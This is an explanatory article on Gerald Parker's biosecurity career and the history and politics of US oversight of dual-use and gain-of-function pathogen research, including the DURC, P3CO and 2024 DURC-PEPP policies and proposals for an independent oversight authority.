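# Gerald Parker on biosecurity, dual-use research and AI-enabled biological risk

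## Who is Gerald Parker, and how did the US come to regulate dangerous pathogen research?

Gerald W. Parker is an American veterinarian and former Army officer who spent 36 years in government, working mainly on defenses against biological weapons and epidemics. He has since argued for closer control of a small class of laboratory experiments that could produce a pathogen able to start a pandemic. For more than twenty years, Americans have disputed how to govern this research. Parker commanded a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens and later chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel of outside experts that advises on request and cannot make policy.

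Parker has served under both Republican and Democratic administrations. Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response and often consulted Parker, called him "deeply knowledgeable, serious, not particularly partisan" in CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*, a report on Parker's selection for a White House post in 2025. Parker has told Congress that he testifies for himself and not for his employers or advisory boards, so his opinions are separate from NSABB's recommendations and the papers he has co-written.

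### Career and advisory work

Gerald Parker served in the Army from 1977 to 2004 as a researcher, teacher, program director and laboratory commander, according to an archived government biography, *Dr. Gerald Parker*. Other biographies list 26 years of active duty. He commanded the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), which develops medical defenses against biological threats. Parker moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in April 2004 and to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in July 2005.

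At HHS he became the first principal deputy assistant secretary for preparedness and response, the second-ranking post in the office that handles health emergencies. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Gerald W. Parker, Jr., DVM, PhD* credits him with coordinating federal medical responses to Hurricane Katrina, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Haiti earthquake. He later oversaw chemical and biological defense at the Pentagon as a deputy assistant secretary, then joined Texas A&M University. He returned to HHS as a senior adviser from August 2020 to February 2021, during the COVID-19 response.

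That commission is a panel of former members of Congress and senior officials who recommend changes to US biodefense. Parker had a limited role there. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) and *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024) list him among the ex officio members, separately from the commissioners. Being listed there does not mean he endorsed the recommendations.

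### The Texas A&M program

Parker's academic base was the pandemic and biosecurity policy program at the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs, part of Texas A&M's Bush School of Government & Public Service. *Establishment of the Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center* (Welsh, 2024) dates the program to 2014, while the institute's director, Andrew Natsios, has given 2015. Mark Welsh, then the university's president, asked its regents to turn the program, which had about $3 million in its accounts, into a permanent center with Parker as director. The Bush School announced the center in October 2024.

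The center writes policy papers, teaches, and brings officials and researchers together. The Scowcroft Institute's *Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center* describes an annual summit with a simulated outbreak, in which graduate students manage the response as events unfold. Some of them then write a paper on what went wrong and what they learned.

The program's early papers dealt mostly with natural outbreaks. The first, from 2017, criticized slow international responses, an ineffective World Health Organization and the absence of unified biosecurity leadership in the United States, according to Texas A&M Today's *Growing Threat Of Global Pandemics Addressed In Scowcroft Institute White Paper*. Later papers dealt more with laboratories. Texas A&M University's *Publications* lists a 2020 paper on balancing scientific advancement with national security, a 2024 review of the origins of COVID-19,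 and two papers on laboratory oversight from January 2025. Parker co-wrote one of the two 2025 papers with four colleagues. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a federal agency to oversee the safety and security of pathogen research.

### The case for preparing between outbreaks

Parker's views on laboratories are part of a broader argument about preparedness, which he presented to a House health subcommittee in June 2023. Congress was then considering whether to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a 2006 law that gives the federal government authority to prepare for and respond to health emergencies. The law's current term was due to end that September.

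Parker asked for a deputy assistant to the President in charge of biodefense, global health security and pandemic preparedness. He also stressed working closely with the state and local officials who face an emergency first, and wanted the law to cover hazards from new technologies as well as new diseases. "We must avoid fighting the last war," he said, according to *Texas A&M Expert Testifies On Preparing For Future Public Health Threats*, from the Texas A&M School of Veterinary Medicine & Biomedical Sciences.

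Parker had laid out the reasoning more fully a year earlier, in his *Statement for the Record* (2022) to the Senate homeland security committee. Congress tends to provide emergency money once a crisis has begun, and attention fades when the crisis ends. Vaccines, stockpiles and working relationships take years to build, so funding matters most between crises. Responsibility for biological threats is also scattered across departments, and no department can make the others follow it. When Parker joined Homeland Security in 2004, its science directorate was setting out to lead biodefense research across the government, and it had some early success. Over time, he recalled, other agencies "were not receptive to being 'coordinated'" by it. He concluded that only the White House could coordinate the departments.

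His best evidence is the national plan for pandemic influenza from 2005 to 2009. Congress approved about $6 billion in 2006, which Parker describes as the first appropriation for a pandemic made before one began. The plan contained more than 300 tasks, each with a lead department accountable for progress. He also cites Operation Warp Speed, the joint HHS and Defense Department program that delivered COVID-19 vaccines eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence became public.

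By Parker's own account, the influenza plan was a mixed success. It was supposed to move vaccine makers from growing virus in eggs to growing it in cells, but nearly fifteen years later most US influenza vaccines still came from eggs. Some departments also complained that the White House micromanaged them. Parker was a senior HHS official while the plan was in force, so he was judging work he had been close to. His account makes a decent case that central leadership can get departments to act, but such leadership could not remove the technical and financial obstacles to cell-based vaccine production.

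### The terms of the dispute

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. For example, a study of how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic helps doctors choose treatments, but it could also help an attacker make an infection harder to treat. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is the small part of dual-use life science research that US policy selects for extra review.

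Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is routine, such as giving bacteria a human gene so that they produce insulin. The dispute is over work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Parker thinks the government was wrong in 2014 to call the dangerous work "gain of function", because the phrase describes a common laboratory procedure. He thinks the name has confused scientists, policymakers and the public ever since.

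Biosafety is protection against accidents with pathogens. The last smallpox death, in 1978, followed a breach at a British laboratory. Biosecurity is protection against theft or deliberate misuse, and an American case from the 1990s shows why it is needed. Someone improperly ordered plague bacteria from a supplier, and mail fraud was the only crime the authorities could charge. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily poses both kinds of risk, because the virus might escape and a published method might help someone who wants to use it as a weapon. US rules have tended to address one kind of risk at a time.

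### From the Fink report to the P3CO framework

Parker told the history of those rules in his *Statement for the Record* (2023), written for the House subcommittee investigating the COVID-19 pandemic. His account begins in 1975, when scientists who had called for a halt to the first genetic engineering experiments met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume them under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued its guidelines the next year. A federal biosafety manual for laboratories followed in 1984.

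After the plague order, Congress passed a law in 1996 that led to controls on transfers of 38 dangerous agents. It went further after the anthrax letters of 2001, and laboratories that hold a "select agent" must now register, accept inspections and put staff through FBI background checks. These laws control who may possess a pathogen but do not cover what scientists learn from it and publish.

The National Research Council took up that problem in 2004 in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It named seven categories of experiment that should not go ahead without additional review:

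- making a vaccine ineffective;
- conferring resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless organism virulent;
- making a pathogen more transmissible;
- changing the range of hosts it can infect;
- helping it evade diagnosis or detection;
- turning a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

According to Parker, the White House set up NSABB in 2005, shortly after the report. In 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, but the government did not act on it for five years.

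A dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu studies changed its mind. The studies, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had produced strains of highly pathogenic avian influenza that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. Public health and security specialists feared that the detailed methods in the papers could help a hostile state or terrorists. The scientists involved replied that the work was essential to public health and that existing biosafety rules were enough. The director of NIH and Anthony Fauci, the director of its infectious disease institute, backed the research, though Fauci acknowledged that others might repeat such work carelessly in laboratories without proper controls.

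The government issued its DURC policies in 2012 and 2014. They covered only research that used one of 15 pathogens and toxins in one of seven kinds of experiment, which were much like those in the Fink report. Their purpose was biosecurity, which meant keeping the products and findings of research from people who would misuse them.

One month after the second policy, the White House science office paused funding for new gain-of-function research on avian influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This time the cause was biosafety, because several leading American laboratories had had serious incidents and the new DURC policy had not been written to address accidents.

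During the pause the government asked NSABB for options, and the earlier argument resumed. Scientists in the field said the knowledge was vital for vaccines and outweighed a small chance of an accident. Other scientists, some of them organized as the Cambridge Working Group, doubted the benefits and thought the chance of starting a pandemic was too high. In May 2016 the board recommended letting a small subset of risky studies continue under restrictions, after a rigorous weighing of risks and benefits and a further review by people above the funding agency. It also encouraged safer methods that did not require making a dangerous new virus.

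That report informed the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, which HHS adopted in December 2017 as the pause ended. Instead of "gain of function", the framework used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" (ePPP), meaning a pathogen that could start a pandemic because laboratory work has made it more transmissible or more virulent. Funding agencies must refer proposals likely to involve such a pathogen to HHS for a second review.

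The second review takes place above the funding agency, as NSABB wanted, but its weak point is that it covers only the projects the agency refers. Parker told Congress in 2023 that agencies had referred just three projects since 2017. He added that nobody knew how many they should have referred. Without that number, the low count could reflect either a lax system or a field in which very few people do this kind of work. Parker put more of the blame on the framework itself, a six-page document that came without worked examples, training materials, a standard for weighing risks against benefits, or funding.

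### A patchwork of reactions

In Parker's view, American oversight grew over four decades by reacting to each new technology, threat or lapse, and officials kept revising single policies without examining the whole. His chronology supports this for government action, which mostly came after a scare, but warnings and ideas often came earlier. The Asilomar scientists acted on risks that were still unknown, and NSABB had a plan ready in 2007.

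The result, as Parker described it in 2023, was a set of rules with different triggers and very different legal force.

| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines (1976) | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Guidance, and a condition of federal funding |
| Federal biosafety manual (1984) | Laboratory practices, equipment and facilities | Guidance that funders can require |
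| Select agent rules (1996, 2002) | 68 listed pathogens and toxins | Law |
| DURC policies (2012, 2014) | 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment | Policy for federally funded research |
| P3CO framework (2017) | Proposals likely to involve an ePPP | Policy for federal funding decisions |

Parker calls the system comprehensive, says the NIH guidelines and the biosafety manual have worked for the vast majority of infectious disease research, and notes that agencies can update guidance faster than Congress can change a law. But he objects that the strictest rules follow a list of agents, while some pathogens outside the list spread more easily than those on it. A scientist needs an FBI check to work with a select agent, but not to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen that isn't on the list. If a laboratory did such enhancement work on an unlisted virus with private money, none of the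 binding rules in the table would apply.

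## What did Parker's advisory board recommend in 2023, and who objected?

Parker chaired NSABB when the government asked it to review two parts of this patchwork, the DURC policies and the P3CO framework. In 2023 the board proposed merging them and broadening their scope. Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the plan, but many virologists feared it would slow ordinary research. The White House adopted much of it in May 2024, but only for federally funded research.

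### The charge and the vote

HHS had first asked the board in January 2020 to evaluate the DURC policies and advise on how much to tell the public about ePPP research. COVID-19 interrupted the work for two years. When the members met again on February 28, 2022, Lawrence Tabak, the acting director of NIH, gave them a broader task in two phases, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022). The first was to assess the P3CO framework, including its scope and its effect on research abroad. The second was to assess the DURC policies, including whether a fixed list of pathogens still made sense, and consider combining the two systems. NIH hoped they would finish by the end of the year.

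At that meeting Pamela Silver, a Harvard biologist on the board, asked whether members would examine how agencies had approved particular grants. Parker answered that they would look at the policies as a whole and did not need to examine individual grants. This was a reasonable limit for an advisory body, but it meant the board would not find out how many projects agencies should have referred under the P3CO framework.

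Parker also co-chaired the working group on P3CO with Syra Madad, a public health specialist. Dennis Metzger, an immunologist, led the group on DURC. On January 27, 2023, the board voted unanimously to accept 13 draft recommendations with some changes, as NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record. One change combined the recommendations on foreign and privately funded research, and the final report has 12. NIH posted that report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*, and sent it to the HHS Secretary, according to HHS's *March 6, 2023, Update* (2023).

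### Three reviews in five years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its own study of the P3CO framework nine days before the vote. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the three referrals that Parker later cited to Congress. All three came from the infectious disease institute at NIH and involved influenza.

Two of the three referrals were bird flu projects from 2013 that had stopped during the funding pause. HHS reviewed them in 2018 and let them continue. For the third, the HHS review group recommended funding with extra safeguards, and NIH funded the work after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). Apart from the two older projects, the framework had produced one referral by September 2022.

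GAO partly blamed the wording. Agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP, but HHS had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS officials conceded that the phrase allowed subjective judgment. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although its infectious disease institute had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a project when in doubt.

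GAO concluded that the safeguard was weak because HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, but GAO did not count the proposals HHS had missed. GAO's study was also not wholly separate from the board's work, since the ten experts it interviewed included current or former NSABB members.

A disputed NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how much could depend on the definition. The grant funded research on bat coronaviruses. NIH officials told GAO that the framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. Parker told Congress in October 2023 that NIH should have alerted higher authorities once it recognized gain-of-function research of concern at the Wuhan institute. Parker and NIH disagreed about the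 nature of the work as well as the rule, so clearer wording alone might not have settled the dispute.

GAO also criticized the secrecy of the reviews. HHS did not disclose the qualifications of its reviewers or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived links to this research. GAO replied that HHS could describe the reviewers' expertise without exposing anyone.

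### A single review system

The draft that NSABB (2023) voted on would have replaced the separate DURC and P3CO procedures with one. Scientists would first check whether their work on any human, animal or plant pathogen was likely to have one of the seven effects listed in the DURC policies, such as making a pathogen more virulent. Their institution would then assess the risk and notify the funding agency. If the work might create, transfer or use an ePPP, it would also go to department-level review.

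Under this plan, whether research needed DURC review would depend on what the experiment might do to a pathogen. The existing list of 15 agents was easier to apply, but it could not cover a virus that nobody had yet discovered or thought to add. The board acknowledged that some institutions already reviewed all their pathogen research and that this took extra work. It asked for money, training and a federal office to help institutions decide difficult cases.

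The board also wanted to end the blanket exclusions from P3CO review for vaccine development and production and for surveillance, which includes collecting and sequencing viruses to follow their spread. Officials would judge such work by the pathogen it was likely to produce, with a fast procedure for urgent public health research. Before approving an ePPP project, they would have to establish that no safer method could provide the same benefits and that those benefits justified the remaining risk. The government would then publish a summary of the main reasons for its funding decision.

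The most ambitious recommendation was to apply the same oversight to all such research in the United States, whoever paid for it. NSABB had made a similar recommendation in 2016, and Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, reminded members that the government had never carried it out. Boston University had recently been criticized for an experiment on the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and it said a government committee had not vetted the work partly because no federal money had paid for it, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times. Board members thought closing this gap would probably take an act of Congress, and Parker said, "This will be a hard one to solve."

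The board advised against requiring DURC review of computer modeling and other computer-based research for the time being, though it wanted institutions to be aware of the risks.

### The 2017 and 2023 definitions

The board's working group considered the 2017 definition of a potential pandemic pathogen too narrow. Under both the 2017 and 2023 versions, department-level review depends on whether laboratory work is likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, and whether the resulting pathogen meets the criteria below. The 2023 wording comes from the final report, as Parker gave it to Congress.

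| Test | 2017 framework | 2023 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations" | "likely moderately or highly transmissible" and, as before, "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in human populations" |
| Word joining spread and virulence | "and" | "and/or" |
| Virulence | "likely highly virulent and likely to cause significant morbidity and/or mortality in humans" | "likely moderately or highly virulent" and, as before, "likely to cause significant morbidity and/or mortality in humans" |
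| Further requirement | None | "And, in addition", it is "likely to pose a severe threat" to national security, to public health or to the working of health systems |

Suppose an experiment is likely to produce a virus that spreads very easily but is only moderately virulent, like SARS-CoV-2. The virus passes the 2017 test for spread but can fail the test for virulence because it is not "highly" virulent. The word "and" between the two tests means that it must pass both. The proposal would then escape department-level review.

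Under the 2023 wording, the same virus meets the criteria for both spread and virulence, because being "moderately" virulent is now enough. It also meets the further requirement of posing a severe threat to public health, since it could cause another pandemic like COVID-19. The proposal therefore goes to department-level review. Parker told Congress that the new criteria describe viruses like SARS-CoV-2.

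The outcome under the old definition is less certain than this example suggests. GAO called SARS-CoV-2 an example of a pandemic pathogen. Under the 2017 wording, officials decided whether a virus was highly virulent, and an official could have argued that SARS-CoV-2 was because of its death toll. The framework would not have covered the natural virus in either case, because it applied only to enhanced pathogens.

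The change from "and" to "and/or" also affects pathogens that kill many of the people they infect but spread poorly. Such a pathogen would have failed the 2017 test. Under the 2023 wording, it could qualify on virulence alone if officials also judged it a severe threat. Keeping the category small therefore depends heavily on that judgment.

### Virologists' objections

The day before the vote, 150 virologists warned in a commentary that cumbersome rules would cause "unwarranted constraints on pandemic preparation and response". Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, asked who would decide what was reasonable and what was anticipated, and whether the change would affect a few more studies or nearly all of virology. Seema Lakdawala of Emory University told the board that it is hard to predict how well a virus will spread among people.

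This criticism of the board's wording is fair. GAO had just found "reasonably anticipated" too vague, and the board kept the phrase while applying it to more pathogens. The board did ask the government to write detailed guidance, but scientists had to judge the proposal before any guidance existed.

Lakdawala also opposed ending the exclusion for surveillance. She said that tracking H5N1 bird flu was already overtaxing surveillance systems, and that more regulatory review would slow efforts to understand outbreaks. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature and that delays could hold back antiviral drugs. Mark Denison, a virologist on the board, voted for the recommendations, though he worried about the testing of new antibody treatments and said the draft had no quick way to release harmless work from review.

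Other critics worried about the institutions that would do the extra work. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, warned that fear of liability could lead scientists to avoid important pathogen research. It added that understaffed institutions might shut down whole areas of study, or set the threshold for review so high that they missed chances to add safeguards. If EBRC was right about the second possibility, a wider rule without enough funding could weaken oversight in some places.

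Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the scope was too broad and doubted that the government had the technical capacity to do the reviews. She suggested that the new policy could cover the kind of research that led to the Ebola vaccine. Ebola is often fatal, so her example fits the concern about pathogens that qualify on virulence alone.

### Support from biosecurity experts, and Parker's reply

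Gronvall's colleague Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, took the opposite view of the definition. He said work that could reasonably produce a pathogen with pandemic potential needs the same controls as work on a pathogen already known to have it. "The outcome is what matters," he told the New York Times. Inglesby also wanted the rules to cover private research and every federal agency, and he asked the board to explain more fully how reviewers should conduct and record their assessments. He and other scientists argued that the public should see the assessment of risks and benefits before an experiment begins, which went further than the summary of reasons the board proposed.

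The American Society for Microbiology also welcomed the board's work a week before the vote, in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023), so not all microbiologists were opposed. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research*, the Institute for Progress strongly backed the recommendations, especially a single policy for all federally funded research. Kenneth Bernard, a retired rear admiral on the board, defended the changes by saying that the country had plenty of oversight on paper but little in practice.

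Parker answered the critics in his October 2023 testimony. He said that dangerous ePPP research is an "exceedingly small subset" of all pathogen research, and that people should stop confusing it with the great majority of infectious disease work, which is relatively safe. He argued that the recommendations would strengthen oversight without harming innovation or pandemic preparedness. He said the worry about extra burdens came from the few scientists and institutions that do ePPP research and from their supporters. He said the government should consider their concerns on the merits, but weigh them against its duty to protect the public from a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.

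Parker's reply is persuasive about the last stage of review, which few projects would probably reach, but it does less to answer critics who were thinking about the first stage. Under the board's plan, scientists who worked with any pathogen would have to check for the seven effects, and institutions would have to assess far more than the 15 listed agents. The plan could therefore create paperwork for many laboratories even if it restricted very few experiments. Rachel Levinson, another board member, wanted the government to study how a new policy affected institutions and funding agencies. This argument lacked that kind of evidence. Parker also underestimated the range of his critics, since Gronvall was a biosafety specialist and Denison sat on his own board.

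### What the 2024 policy adopted

The White House science office issued the DURC-PEPP policy in May 2024, to take effect on May 6, 2025. It would replace the two DURC policies and the P3CO documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The policy adopted the board's single system, with dual use research of concern in Category 1 and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential in Category 2. The rules apply to federally funded work in the United States and abroad, from proposal to completion.

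The policy also gave scientists a larger role in identifying risky work. Virginia Tech instructs them to declare potential Category 2 research in their proposals, and the funding agency then decides whether it qualifies.

The White House took only part of the board's advice on the definition. A potential pandemic pathogen must now be "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population" and likely to cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality". An enhanced virus like SARS-CoV-2 meets this definition because moderate disease is enough, but a deadly pathogen that spreads poorly does not, because the White House kept the requirement for both spread and disease. That removed one of the broadest readings of the board's text. The policy also has a version of the board's further requirement. According to Temple University's *DURC Experimental Outcomes of Concern*, the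 pathogen must be one that "may pose a significant threat" to public health, health systems or national security.

The virologists also got some of what they wanted on surveillance and vaccines. The policy generally keeps such work out of Category 2 if it meets conditions listed in guidance from Texas Tech University. Surveillance qualifies if scientists do not modify the pathogen in ways that could make it a pandemic threat. Vaccine work qualifies if it leaves the pathogen weaker and less transmissible than the natural form. Antiviral research qualifies if any drug-resistant strains are unlikely to become pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. These exemptions are narrower than the old blanket exclusions, but they keep much routine work out of the highest level of review.

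The policy only partly followed the board's advice to abandon lists. Category 2 depends on what a pathogen can do, but Category 1 still relies on specified agents and risk groups, though it covers many more agents than the original 15. The Congressional Research Service expected that the policy could increase the number of projects that count as DURC, as critics of the board's plan had feared.

Privately funded research, which the new policy generally does not cover, remained the largest omission.

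## What did Parker want Congress to change, and what happened in the White House?

Parker supported the May 2024 policy but thought it needed help from Congress to work. In testimony to the House in October 2023 and the Senate in July 2024, he asked for legal force, money and reporting of laboratory accidents. Above all, he wanted an independent federal authority to oversee biosafety and biosecurity, separate from the agencies that fund the research. He joined the White House staff in 2025. In May, an executive order overlapped with several of his proposals but did not create the authority, and he resigned in July.

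### A law behind the policy

Parker told the Senate that the 2024 policy was a significant step forward, then described its weaknesses. It was not a law. Agencies could withdraw funding from scientists who broke the rules, but had historically been reluctant to do so. The policy also gave universities new duties without new money, and Parker wrote that "unfunded mandates often fail." Universities usually pay for biosafety out of general overhead, where it competes with their other operating costs.

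Parker thought Congress could find the money in existing budgets. Regulating all select agents cost $26.5 million in 2016, when NIH's infectious disease institute had $4.7 billion for research.

Parker also argued that the policy had weakened federal control over privately funded work. The 2014 DURC policy covered all relevant research at any institution that received federal money, including privately funded projects. The new policy only asked these institutions to attest that they applied the same internal controls to their privately funded projects. Parker asked Congress to extend oversight to institutions with no federal money as well.

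According to figures cited in a January 2025 white paper by Snyder, Parker and colleagues, about a quarter of research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. About a quarter of that, or a modest 6% of the total, gets no federal oversight.

The white paper's main example is an illegal facility in Reedley, California. In December 2022 a city inspector found nearly a thousand mice and samples of about twenty infectious agents in a supposedly empty warehouse. Federal select agent officials concluded from the labels, without testing any samples, that no select agents were present. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decided it had no authority to help with testing or cleanup. The white paper concedes that the site had little laboratory equipment and probably wasn't doing research, so Reedley is better evidence of confusion among agencies than of dangerous private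 experiments.

### Accidents, and a single laboratory

Parker told the House in 2023 that "laboratory accidents are rarely a threat to public health, until they are." In 2019, American laboratories sent the select agent program 219 reports of possible exposures or of releases beyond the primary containment barriers. The laboratories referred 1,076 people for medical assessment. Nobody fell ill or died, and no infection spread.

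Parker concluded from these figures that laboratories can report promptly when the law requires it and that mishaps are frequent. The figures are less useful for judging how dangerous the mishaps were, because they include possible exposures as well as confirmed ones. They also cover only select agents. For other pathogens, Parker said, the fullest public information came from journalists and others who had used freedom of information requests, often with legal action.

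Parker asked Congress to make incident reporting mandatory for all research with hazardous pathogens. In 2024 he added a proposal for a confidential, no-fault system that would let laboratory workers report accidents and near misses without fear of liability, except in cases such as fraud or criminal negligence. His model was aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration combines mandatory and voluntary reporting.

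Parker's most restrictive idea was that Congress and the administration should consider confining ePPP research to one federal laboratory. He named the Department of Homeland Security's National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center because the government had built it to assess biological threats using similar experimental methods. This would free universities from the liability and extra paperwork.

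Using one site would reduce the number of places from which an enhanced virus could escape. It would not reduce the risk of someone misusing published results, and the government's own laboratory would still need independent oversight. Parker left the idea out of his eight recommendations to the Senate the following year.

The argument over how COVID-19 began was behind all of this. Parker told the House that the virus could plausibly have come from either a natural spillover from animals or a research accident. He blamed the Chinese government for destroying and concealing evidence, and he wanted a bipartisan commission like the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. He also said that some research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had been unnecessarily dangerous. Neither that judgment nor his case for reform depends on whether the pandemic began there. Even if COVID-19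 came from an animal, a future research accident could still start a pandemic.

### Why separate oversight from funding?

Parker objected mainly that the agencies that fund risky research also help decide whether it is too risky. Those agencies, and the institutions they fund, are judged by scientific progress and publications, and their biosafety staff can come under pressure. No single senior official is responsible for biosafety and biosecurity across the government, so in Parker's view both keep losing out to other priorities.

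At the 2023 hearing, Parker asked only for a study of the options and warned about adding bureaucracy. By the July 2024 hearing, he was asking Congress to establish the authority.

In 2023 he had cited Britain and Canada as countries with more effective systems, because they separate oversight from the bodies that fund and conduct research. Britain is the better example because its biosafety regulator is part of a department that neither funds life science research nor manages laboratories. The Public Health Agency of Canada regulates work with human pathogens but also runs the country's highest-containment laboratory, in Winnipeg. In his 2024 testimony, Parker mentioned only Britain.

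The white paper compares scientific output to show that stricter systems need not drive research away. For every million dollars of government life science funding in 2020, the United States produced about 7 publications, Britain 24, Canada 46 and Switzerland 64. These ratios are crude because they leave out private and charitable research funding. The comparison makes it hard to argue that a consolidated regulator is incompatible with strong science, but it can't show what the regulation costs.

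Snyder and colleagues also offer some new evidence on how many projects escape review, a question GAO and Parker had left open. They count four referrals under the P3CO framework between 2017 and 2024, and compare this with a survey in which 53 of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might generate an ePPP. Snyder and colleagues think the survey overstates the true number, since some respondents worked at the same institution and others may have misunderstood the definition. Even if the true number is much lower than the survey suggests, four referrals looks low.

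### How the authority would work

The white paper, co-written by Robert Kadlec, who headed the HHS preparedness office from 2017 to 2021, proposes an agency that would report directly to the President. The President could remove its director only for cause. The agency's rules would have the force of law and would apply to all relevant research in the United States, whoever paid for it.

For a project that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, the process would run as follows:

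1. The scientist and the institution report the project to the authority.
2. The authority decides whether the project meets the definition, which would now include pathogens that threaten animals or plants.
3. If it does, the work stops or waits while a panel inside the authority weighs the risks and benefits.
4. The panel approves the project, rejects it or requires more safeguards.

DURC would get lighter oversight. Institutions could review it themselves and send their results to the authority, which could overrule them only if they made an egregious error.

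The agency would take over the select agent program from CDC and the Department of Agriculture, along with most permits for importing human and animal pathogens. Its regulations would replace the 2024 policy. NIH and CDC would keep writing their biosafety guidelines under the agency's oversight, and NSABB would move into it. Criminal investigations, export controls and the Homeland Security laboratory that Parker had suggested in 2023 would stay outside the agency.

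The authority would also register and inspect laboratories that do high-risk work, with fewer inspections for those with good records. It could track purchases of equipment that has few other uses, such as the protective suits worn in the highest-containment laboratories. Staff could search published papers for research that nobody had reported. These powers matter because, if the reviewers only moved to a new agency, they would still depend on scientists and their institutions to report the work.

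A separate incident board would collect accident reports and look for patterns. Its staff would work apart from the regulators, who could not use the reports to punish people except in cases such as recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Another office would answer scientists' questions and protect those who followed its advice from legal penalties. The agency would also fund studies of which safety measures work. A 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory infections could not identify the immediate cause in 80% of cases, and the paper suggests that some current requirements may add cost without adding safety.

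The paper gives no budget for the authority. It reports that one high-containment institution spends more than $1 million and a thousand staff hours a year on compliance, and the authors expect a single set of rules to reduce such burdens. That is plausible for laboratories that now answer to several agencies, but private laboratories that answer to none would face new costs, as would taxpayers. Some of the scientists the authors consulted thought the present system was good enough, or that any reorganization would slow research. The authors also accept that Congress might prefer to put the authority inside an existing department, as it did with the Federal Aviation Administration.

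### The other Senate witnesses

Three other experts testified with Parker on July 11, 2024. *Risky Research* (2025), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, shows how far they agreed with him.

Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH and White House science official, was the most cautious. She thought the American system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and she worried more about laboratories abroad. She said that rigid rules might not adapt to new threats, and that it was easy to "lose sight of the risk of not doing the research". The risk is that scientists learn less about pathogens, leaving the country less ready for the next outbreak.

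Parker answered that most preparation, including surveillance, vaccine development and manufacturing, doesn't require anyone to create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. In his written statement he doubted that enhanced viruses help much with vaccine design, because a natural virus is unlikely to evolve along the same path as one made in a laboratory. His reply is reasonable for the small set of experiments he wanted to limit. Wolinetz's warning applies more strongly to the authority's wider powers over laboratory standards, where a slow or badly written regulation could affect many more scientists. She also supported two of Parker's other ideas, no-fault reporting and more research on biosafety.

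Robert Redfield, who directed the CDC from 2018 to 2021, wanted to go further than Parker. He believed COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and he called for a moratorium on gain-of-function research until the public as well as scientists had debated its value. He knew of no advanced vaccine or treatment that had come from such work. Parker said only that research that could produce pandemic pathogens should be "limited and regulated".

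Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the sharpest argument for independence. He said that Parker, as chair of NSABB, reported to the department whose research he was supposed to oversee, and that "they can dismiss him or ignore him as they please". The government's slow response to the board's 2007 plan supports his point. Esvelt wanted an independent board that included security specialists and members of the public. He also thought the government regulated much other biomedical research too heavily, so a stronger regulator would not have to mean more rules for everyone.

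### Rand Paul's bill

Senator Rand Paul, then the committee's senior Republican, had introduced the Risky Research Review Act the day before the hearing. He shared Parker's complaint about conflicts of interest, but his bill would create a much narrower body than the one Parker wanted.

| | White paper's authority | Paul's bill, as he described it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Independent regulatory agency | Independent board in the executive branch |
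| Research covered | High-risk work with any source of funding | High-risk life science research with federal funding |
| Main power | Approves or stops the most dangerous projects and sets laboratory standards | Approves proposals before agencies release the money |
| Who decides | A review panel inside the agency | Scientists and national security experts from outside government |
| Accident reports, training and safety research | Included | Not part of his description |

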